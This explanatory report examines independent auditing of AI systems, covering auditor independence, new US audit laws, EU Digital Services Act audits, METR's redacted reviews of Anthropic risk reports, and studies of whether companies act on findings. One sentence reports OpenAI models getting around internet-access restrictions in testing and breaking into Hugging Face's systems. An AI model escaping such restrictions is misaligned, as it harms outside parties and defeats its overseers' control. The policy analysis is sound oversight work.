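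Judgements are harder to check than measurements. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, so a large gap between the auditor's and back-checker's readings was good evidence of a false report. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. Two AI auditors could also disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access, and measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Until auditors usually agree, it would be unfair to cut an auditor's pay because a back-checker reached a different verdict.

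Plants cleaned up because they expected penalties for bad readings. A developer that expects no penalty can ignore an audit report even when it is accurate.

Audits of hiring tools are closer to the Gujarat audits than audits of frontier models are. New York's rule sets a fixed formula for impact ratios, so a second firm could recalculate them from the same data at little cost. The city could assign auditors at random and fund these checks with a levy on employers. This would probably make the audits more accurate, but there is less reason to expect it to make hiring fairer, because the law doesn't penalise a low ratio.

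### Safeguards for independence

The reform closest to Gujarat's would be to stop companies from choosing or paying their auditors. *Outsider Oversight* recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the fees. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, such as insurers, business customers and the industry as a whole through a levy. Insurers have reason to want accurate results, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular alternative, because there is little evidence on how these alternatives work. They call for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026.

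Until companies stop paying their auditors, limiting the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client would make losing a contract less damaging. Other fields often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Such a limit would be hard to apply in frontier AI because there are so few companies. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the White House accord, all paying equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each. It could stay below the limit by also auditing banks or hospitals, or regulators could set a higher limit for AI.

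The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 after the Enron scandal. It sets standards for the auditors of public companies, inspects their work and disciplines those who break the rules. *Outsider Oversight* proposes a similar board for AI, which could require auditor rotation, ban auditors from selling other services to their clients and vet people who need access to confidential systems.

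In one study from the review, financial auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it couldn't, most of whom audited foreign companies. Inspections also drove some of the weaker auditors out of the market. This suggests that oversight can help even while companies keep paying their auditors. Brundage and colleagues support a board like the PCAOB for frontier AI but warn that the industry or a government could capture it. They want many of its members to come from outside AI and auditing, and more than one government to have a say in appointing them.

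**Disclosure and cooling-off periods.** Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want people who move between an AI company and an audit firm to wait before working on that company's audits. Strict rules would exclude many of the most knowledgeable people, because AI experts often hold shares in AI companies and may be unable to sell shares in private ones quickly. They therefore propose that lead auditors hold no shares directly in the company being audited, while other team members may hold shares if they disclose them. A recent employee could answer a narrow technical question as a subcontractor but couldn't lead the audit. Disclosure lets readers take a conflict into account, though they still have to guess how much it affected the findings.

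ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation bodies can use it to check these certifiers. In the US, the American National Standards Institute accredits companies that certify against ISO's AI standards, according to *Enhancing AI Accountability*, a 2024 article by BSA, a software industry association.

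This adds a check on the auditor's competence and conduct. But the certificate covers the company's policies and processes, so a certifier could correctly confirm that the bank has a procedure for reviewing its grading rule without discovering that the rule is wrong. The company also still hires the certifier. Gujarat's auditors needed regular recertification too, and they still reported false readings.

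### New laws on who may audit AI

In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws intended to create a market of qualified AI auditors. One of them, AB 1405, sets up a state registry and prohibits unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for both bills. CIO Dive reports that the registry comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

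The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in July, describes two standards for auditors to apply. The minimum standard would establish whether a system complies with state law, and the advanced standard whether it goes well beyond that. Only auditors with proven expertise, called independent verification organisations, could apply the advanced standard. The July bill also listed conflicts of interest among the grounds for suspending or ending an auditor's registration.

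That version gave the work to a new seven-member commission. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't have the expertise to judge standards for fields as different as healthcare, finance and transport. The final law instead calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups of interested parties, according to the Transparency Coalition.

Neither law requires a company to have an audit, and a developer that wants one can choose any registered auditor. Under the July version of SB 813, failing to meet a standard also wouldn't by itself make a company liable. Lawmakers had already dropped outside audits from several other bills, including SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) told CIO Dive that the new laws are a first step towards a system in which more audits are required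 or expected.

The ban on unregistered auditors could be a problem for journalists and academics if it covered their tests. The July text of SB 813 defined an AI auditor as someone who audits on behalf of a third party. Under that definition, a newspaper that tested chatbots for its own readers wouldn't need to register. The effect of AB 1405 on uninvited testers depends on whether it defines auditors the same way.

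Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. Developers must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs. The auditor must describe any conflicts of interest and how it manages them, and name the people who worked on the audit. A lead auditor must sign the results.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of audit. Under the 22 July text, large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verification organisation to assess whether their frameworks are good enough. The organisation would report at least every six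 months. The bill was not law in early December, and one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since revised it.

| | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Illinois (SB 315) | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit required? | No | Yearly for large frontier developers | Yearly for large developers; also at least every six months for very large ones |
| Who may do it? | Registered auditors | Outside auditors who follow accepted standards | Competent outside auditors; licensed organisations for the six-monthly reports |
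| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The developer | The developer |
| Main independence rule | Standards for registered auditors | Auditors must report conflicts of interest | No financial interest in either direction for the yearly audit; licensees must show independence from the AI industry |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed safeguards of the three. Developers couldn't tie the yearly auditor's pay to the result. A licensed organisation would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have less opportunity to get an unwelcome finding removed first. The organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give auditors a reason to be strict even when the client would prefer leniency.

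In all three, however, the company still chooses its auditor. On a narrow reading of the FRONTIER Act, even a competitor might qualify to do the yearly audit, because it can have a strong interest in a developer's failure without owning any of its shares. The licensing rules would exclude competitors from the six-monthly reports. Anthropic's proposal is the closest to Gujarat's central fund. In its policy framework of June 2026, Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. It also wants evaluators to be largely free to publish their concerns.

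### The case against mandatory outside audits

BSA, whose members would be among the companies audited, argues that governments shouldn't require outside audits of AI until there are international standards for them. Without standards, two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same system, and a company wouldn't know how to prepare. BSA adds that few auditors understand complex AI systems and that no body comparable to the PCAOB supervises AI auditors. It prefers internal impact assessments, which regulators can request during an investigation.

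CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment but acknowledges that it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend. Brundage and colleagues, who also favour audits, warn that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages them to cut corners. But if governments wait to require audits, few people will train as auditors, and there will be little experience to base standards on. A government could start with claims that auditors can already check, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised, and add harder questions later. Illinois has roughly taken this approach by asking for audits of compliance.

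A second objection is that an outside audit may expose trade secrets or customers' personal data, and that every transfer gives attackers another chance to steal them. *Outsider Oversight* replies that every audit system it surveyed gives auditors some access to confidential information. The US standards institute NIST, for example, tests facial recognition software through an interface, which protects the vendors' models. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require the yearly auditors to work on their premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These measures protect models better than they protect customers, because an auditor who reads chat logs sees private conversations even on the developer's premises. Removing names from the logs first and showing auditors only a sample would reduce the harm.

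Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers than for small companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit would cost up to $600,000. That is 0.12% of annual revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold, but it could ruin a start-up that sells a hiring tool. Revenue thresholds address this problem for frontier models. They work less well for hiring, where a small vendor's tool can affect as many applicants as a large one's, so a cheaper audit with a fixed formula may work better there.

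Industry is no longer united on whether to require independent audits. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, and OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments. Established companies can afford audits more easily than new competitors, so their support doesn't show that the cost would be manageable for everyone.

Gujarat's old system was a mandatory outside audit with technical standards, certified auditors and severe penalties on paper, which is much of what BSA wants to see first. It still produced false passes in 29% of reports, and the regulator considered the audits useless for enforcement. This complicates the argument for both sides, because neither standards nor a legal requirement was enough to make the audits honest. A law that requires AI audits but lets each company choose and pay its auditor would repeat the part of Gujarat's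 system that failed, unless someone also checked the auditors' work.

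## What audit reports disclose

Outsiders can check an auditor's work only if they can see enough of it. If a bank writes on its website that an independent auditor has reviewed its chatbot, readers learn only that an audit took place. The bank could also publish the audit's method, its findings or the evidence behind them, and different people would use each.

| What the company discloses | Who can use it | What for |
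|---|---|---|
| That an audit took place | Customers, regulators | Asking for the report; checking whether the company met a duty to have one |
| The method | Other auditors and researchers | Judging whether the tests could have found a given fault; repeating them |
| The findings | The public, business customers, regulators | Deciding whether to use or buy the system, or where to investigate |
| The underlying evidence | Regulators, researchers | Recalculating the results; applying a different criterion |

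Findings often reach the public without the method, and people can then read too much into them. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also wrote that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have been surprising. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year before, without mentioning the range or the restriction to well-specified tasks.

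### How to read a pass

A reader needs eight facts about the audit to know what a pass means. The table shows how leaving one of them out of the bank's report could mislead its customers.

| Fact | What the reader might not realise |
|---|---|
| Version | The bank has replaced the chatbot's model since the audit |
| Period | The auditor tested in March, and the bank changed its fees in April |
| Criterion | "Accurate" meant that the fee was right, even if the answer omitted an exemption |
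| Access | The auditor sent questions but never saw the logs |
| Sample | The auditor read 100 answers, so the failure rate could still be 3% |
| Exclusions | The auditor tested only answers in English |
| Payment | The bank paid the auditor, who also sells it advice |
| Right of review | The bank could change the report before publication |

METR's short summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 names the version and states that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text (METR, 2026). METR had ten business days of access to the model but ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on background information and on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Readers can therefore tell that the conclusions depend heavily on the company's figures.

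Exclusions in audit reports are easy to overlook. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February. According to a footnote, the claims in both documents are limited to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither document applies to Claude Mythos Preview. Someone who knew only that METR had reviewed Anthropic's latest risk report could easily have assumed that the review covered Mythos Preview.

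METR's website also labels its evaluations by whether the developer took part. Of the 15 evaluation reports in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 were done in partnership with developers. The other three, which covered DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, had no company involvement. The developers therefore had no chance to soften the text of those three reports, but METR also had no inside information.

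### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union has the most developed system of published audits. Its Digital Services Act places the strictest duties on online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. The law combines internal and external checks:

1. An internal compliance function, separate from the operating teams, monitors whether the company follows the law. Its head reports directly to the company's management body.
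2. At least once a year, an outside auditor examines the company's compliance and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.
3. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to write an implementation report. It must explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or justify not following them.
4. The company publishes the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the audit.

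The compliance officers resemble internal auditors, but they also advise the managers they monitor, so they may check decisions they helped make. The outside auditors can't accept a fee that depends on the result or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. They also can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, but the company still chooses and pays them.

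Companies published the first round of reports in late 2024. Under the Commission's audit rules, failing a single duty makes the overall opinion negative. Several companies received a negative opinion even though their auditors judged them compliant with most duties. If a company had 50 duties and an independent 2% chance of failing each, it would get a negative opinion 64% of the time. The conclusions on individual duties are therefore much more informative than the overall opinion.

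Auditors declined to give a conclusion on some duties because the Commission was already investigating the company over them. The law permits this if the auditor explains why. The caution is understandable, since the Commission might soon contradict the auditor, but it leaves gaps in the public report where the regulator had doubts. A reader who counted only negative conclusions could think a company under investigation had done better than one that wasn't.

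Researchers predicted some of the weaknesses. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021), while the law was still a proposal, that powerful platforms could capture the auditors they hire. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann argue in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that the standard methods of traditional audit firms could crowd out more ambitious technical tests. The law makes this more likely because it requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, such as harm to elections, but sets no numerical threshold. An auditor may therefore find it safer to check that the company followed a procedure.

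Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a user sees, are clearly covered. A designated platform has to explain the main criteria its recommender uses and offer at least one version that isn't based on profiling the user. An auditor can check both fairly easily. The platform must also assess whether the recommender contributes to systemic risks, and that assessment is much harder to audit.

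The audits can cover a chatbot if it is part of a designated service, for example as a feature of a social network. The Commission could also designate a chatbot that searches the web as a search engine in its own right. Otherwise, this law does not require yearly audits of a chatbot, however many people use it.

The law also lets approved researchers request data from designated companies to study systemic risks, so they can investigate questions the auditor did not ask.

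### METR's reviews of Anthropic

No comparable system of public audits applies to American AI companies, but Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports and has let METR review parts of them. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a security perspective, notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for revealing alarming information that it didn't have to disclose.

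One section of the report covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps to build its successor, dangerous abilities could arrive before the company's safeguards. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this speedup, which the company meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

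The difference between "almost two" and "two" was therefore important, and the public and private versions of the August report described the speedup differently (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In the public version, Anthropic said that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

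METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that calling the result roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers couldn't tell how close that estimate was to the threshold, and only someone with both versions could have noticed the omission.

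In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the report's main conclusion on this subject, that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July. However, METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

METR had found a different problem with the February report. Anthropic had relied on non-public evidence and a survey of 16 staff, and METR considered the conclusion inadequately supported, partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR could make this criticism because it knew the method, which readers could not have learned from a statement that "internal evidence" showed a low risk.

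The terms of METR's work have changed considerably over time:

| METR's work | What METR could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude | Too little for a proper evaluation | METR had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to disclose its findings |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Company information and ten business days with the model | Anthropic could review and edit the text |
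| Misalignment section of the August report, October 2026 | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so |

According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR itself denied that the early pilots were audits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that, in the October review, Anthropic made no redactions and its feedback led only to minor changes, none of them to the conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but a company with a veto can prevent readers from learning that an unfavourable review exists, so published reviews may be more favourable than the full set.

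### The redacted assessment of November 2026

Anthropic gave METR much deeper access for its next assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work.

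METR published its conclusions on 5 November, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers can still examine the benchmark results. Anthropic combines scores from many tests into one index. METR estimated that this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

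A sceptical reader could conclude from these numbers alone that progress had barely accelerated. METR's estimate of about two also depends on redacted evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the case is stronger with that evidence included. That may be right, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn a different conclusion.

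Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, admitted that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. But he considered the missing details commercially sensitive and thought they could help rivals speed up, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues more broadly that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions with the public.

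METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and said the public had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions.

An auditor's right to say where redactions mattered protects readers, because they at least know that the gaps exist. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) compared the full report with the public version, which had five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property. An auditor who has read both versions can tell readers whether the missing text would change the conclusion without revealing what it says.

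A company can also keep information from the public by withholding it from the auditor. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR hadn't reached any conclusion about this division, so there was nothing to redact. Readers know about the change only because METR reported it. Audit reports should always list checks that the auditee cancelled.

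### When secrecy is justified

Security is a good reason to withhold some evidence. A report that explains exactly how to get around a chatbot's filters would help attackers until the company fixes them. Auditors are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with codenames for the most sensitive projects.

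These incidents are a reason to limit who holds the raw evidence, but a weaker reason to withhold numbers that an attacker couldn't use. For example, knowing that a filter fails in 2% of tests helps an attacker much less than knowing which prompts defeat it.

Redactions that protect trade secrets are harder to assess. Competitors could benefit from details of how Anthropic trains its models, and if faster AI development is dangerous, helping them could increase the risk to everyone. But the same argument could justify hiding almost any evidence that a company is speeding up AI development, which is what the public most needs to know in this case. Anthropic also chose what to redact itself. Its motives may have been good, but readers would have more reason to accept the redactions if someone without a commercial interest had approved them.

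Privacy matters most when the evidence consists of people's conversations or job applications. Publishing only totals usually protects privacy, but individuals in a small group may still be identifiable. If an audit reports that a hiring tool rejected the only Native American applicant at a small company, people there may know who she is.

Published tests can also lose their value because developers can train on them. An auditor could publish the scoring rules and a few sample questions, keep the other questions secret, and release old ones after replacing them. Other researchers could then judge the method, though they couldn't fully repeat the test until the questions were released.

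These reasons apply to different parts of a report, so a company rarely needs to withhold all of it. There are several ways to let more people check the evidence without publishing it:

- A regulator receives the full report and the public gets a redacted one. Under the Digital Services Act, companies may remove confidential or security-sensitive information from the public version, but they have to give the authorities the complete report and their reasons for the removals.
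- Selected outsiders see the evidence. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises a METR proposal to share sensitive information with government bodies, external researchers or trusted intermediaries.
- The auditor reports on several companies together. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the industry-level publication, and METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it said so.
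- The company publishes the evidence after a delay. Test scores of an unreleased model, for instance, are usually less sensitive once customers can use the model.

The first option is probably the best for evidence like that in the November assessment, because a regulator can demand an explanation and compare several companies. But it works only if the regulator has staff who can understand the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, describes a similar division of work, in which companies disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and government bodies verify their claims. It recommends that the state strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Where no regulator has the necessary powers, legislators could act instead. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting METR's report at all, but thinks Congress should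 subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

METR recognised in its proposal that a duty to disclose could discourage companies from looking for problems. Requiring companies to run certain tests, as well as to publish what they find, would reduce the advantage of not knowing about problems.

### Systems missing from the inventory

Even a report without redactions covers only systems that the auditor knows about. The office of New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli, which also reviewed New York City's enforcement of its hiring law, examined how the city's agencies govern AI. The first audit, in 2023, sampled agencies including the police and the education department and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes a follow-up that found the city had only partially implemented the recommendations as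 of April 2026.

The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and started a process for assessing risks. But it had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies used. It relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some of the risk assessments were voluntary. The city also had no formal process for the public to raise concerns about AI systems or point out tools missing from the inventory.

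Suppose a city's inventory lists 80 tools, and an auditor examines them all and finds no problems. The auditor could truthfully report that every listed tool passed. But if the city's agencies use 100 tools, 20 have had no audit, and agencies may be least likely to report the tools they have examined least. Employers in New York that post no audit of their hiring tools leave a similar gap.

An auditor can estimate how many tools are missing by comparing the inventory with an independent source, such as purchasing records. Suppose the records reveal 40 AI tools, of which 30 are in the inventory. This suggests that the inventory contains about three-quarters of all tools, so the total would be:

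80 / (30/40) ≈ 107

The auditor has found ten unlisted tools and can expect about 17 more. The calculation assumes that listed and unlisted tools are equally likely to appear in the purchasing records. Free chatbots that staff use without approval would appear in neither source, so the real number could be higher.

The city's technology office responded that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. The increase could come from better reporting or from agencies using more AI, so the count alone doesn't show whether the inventory has become more complete.

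The city was also supposed to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and create a process for public complaints. City Hall said over the summer that the office was moving ahead and that the budget included six positions for it. If the office publishes audits of individual tools, it should also publish an estimate of how many tools it hasn't found.

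## Whether audit findings lead to consequences

Auditors can do careful work, publish all of it and still change nothing. For an audit to hold an organisation to account and get a fault fixed, five things have to happen:

1. The auditor finds the fault.
2. The finding reaches a body that can judge it.
3. That body can impose a consequence.
4. The organisation fixes the fault.
5. Someone verifies the fix.

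At the bank, the external auditor might find that the chatbot omits exemptions and tell the board committee. The committee could threaten to switch the chatbot off. Staff would then correct the answers and the grading rule, and the internal auditors would regrade a new sample. If any step fails, customers may go on paying fees they don't owe. If each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time once the previous ones had, only 33% of faults (0.8⁵) would end in a verified fix.

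### What accountability requires

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European government, where the forum might be a parliament, a court or a journalist. For an AI company, the forum could be a regulator or a committee of the company's own board.

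An audit can inform a forum, meaning a body that can question an organisation and judge its conduct, but it doesn't create one. Bovens doesn't count transparency as accountability because an organisation can publish information without any particular body scrutinising it. For example, thousands of people could read a bank's audit report online without any of them being able to make the bank answer questions.

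Bad publicity can be enough of a consequence without a fine, and so can the possibility of a sanction that nobody uses. Consequences can also come from outside the forum. Bovens gives the example of public audit offices, which can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually can't enforce them. Parliament puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the agency. Most AI auditors have about as much power as an audit office, but often have no equivalent of parliament to act on their findings. The White House accord at least provides board committees as a forum, but it contains no penalties.

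Bovens's definition of accountability covers only the first three links. A minister can explain a failure, take the blame and resign while the agency changes nothing. Accountability makes a fix more likely, but someone still has to check whether the problem was fixed.

Frontier AI companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public gets to read and how to interpret the results, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the think tank Council on Foreign Relations, adds that companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. It also finds no set of industry standards for translating test results into changes in how companies deploy their models.

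Evaluators with better access to AI companies would find more faults, but someone else would still have to make the companies fix them. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, so they have had little chance to find problems inside the companies. In 2026, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites this incident in arguing that evaluators should work inside developers' offices, with access to staff, systems and documents much like an employee's. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026.

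### The Belfer Center's study of 1,120 findings

How often do AI companies act on what outside evaluators find? The best attempt to count is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Harvard research centre published on 18 November 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings:

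| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

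The filtering matters because many findings don't call for a response. For example, a report that a model does well on a chemistry test may give its developer nothing to fix. Developers' own published frameworks define what counts as a hazard, so developers can't easily dismiss the standard as one imposed by outsiders.

The study counted a company's action as a response only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 significant-risk findings (14%) had a specific, proportionate and public response. The other 154, which lacked such a response, make up the study's headline figure of 86%.

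Companies may have fixed some of the faults behind the 86% of serious findings counted as having no response, because a fix counted only if the company announced it and credited the evaluator. If companies publicly credited the evaluator for half of their fixes, the 25 credited fixes would imply 50 in total, or 28% of the findings. If they did so for a quarter, the figure would be 56%. If they did so for one in seven, they would have fixed nearly everything.

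Companies have reasons to keep quiet about fixes. Describing a fix can help attackers find the original weakness, and admitting to a fault can create legal liability. Some faults are also fixed before the public could encounter them. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute says it wants enough testing time to report its results to developers before they release a model. A developer that fixes a problem at that stage may see nothing to announce. Companies also had less than four months to respond to the latest findings before the study came out.

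The 14% figure could also overestimate successful fixes, because a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work. The Belfer Center study concludes that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that others can attribute and verify. Users benefit from a silent fix as much as from an announced one, but the evaluator who found the fault can't tell whether to keep warning people about it.

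The study also found effects on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. A low number is less surprising here, since legislators rarely pass a law in response to one test result. But without binding action, companies can choose whether to respond to most findings.

Repeating the original tests on later versions of the same products is a more direct way to check how many faults companies fixed than counting announcements, which can't settle the question. Two researchers repeated such tests on facial analysis software in 2018.

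### Retesting facial analysis products

In their Gender Shades audit, Buolamwini and Gebru tested how well software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (under the name Face++) classified faces as male or female. They sent the results to the companies in December 2017 with the company names removed, then published them with the names included in February 2018. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

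The gap in this table is the difference in error rates between the group the software classified worst and the group it classified best.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
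| Kairos | – | 6.6% | – | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | – | 8.7% | – | 31.4 points |

All three companies in the original audit released new versions of their software within about seven months. Error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women, the group with the highest rates in 2017 and the largest improvement. In August 2018, Amazon's software still misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

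The improvements look like an effect of the audit, but the comparison with Amazon and Kairos can't confirm this, because nobody had tested those companies in 2017 and they may have been improving too. Stronger evidence is that the improvements came soon after publication and were largest where the audit had found the worst errors. IBM and Microsoft also referred to the audit when they announced their updates. Buolamwini worked on both studies and had an interest in finding an effect, but both measured error rates on the same set of photographs, which leaves little room for interpretation.

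No regulator forced the companies to act. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors at once helped, because each had a reason not to be the last to fix its product. In Bovens's terms, the public and the market were the forum, and embarrassment was the consequence. This kind of pressure works best when customers can compare products and the fault is easy to understand. A finding that software fails on a third of darker-skinned women is easier to act on than one about how a language model reasons during training.

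The retest also showed why an outside party should verify a company's fix. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. Both numbers could be correct, because IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. But customers who relied on IBM's number would have expected about a fifth of the errors the outside test found.

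The improvement covered only the task the auditors had tested. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A company can respond fully to an audit and still leave similar faults elsewhere.

Findings have led to change at frontier AI companies too: OpenAI widened its internal monitoring after an outside review in 2026.

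### Which audits achieve accountability

*AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with the work of journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms, consultancies and companies. It found that only a subset of audits had led to accountability.

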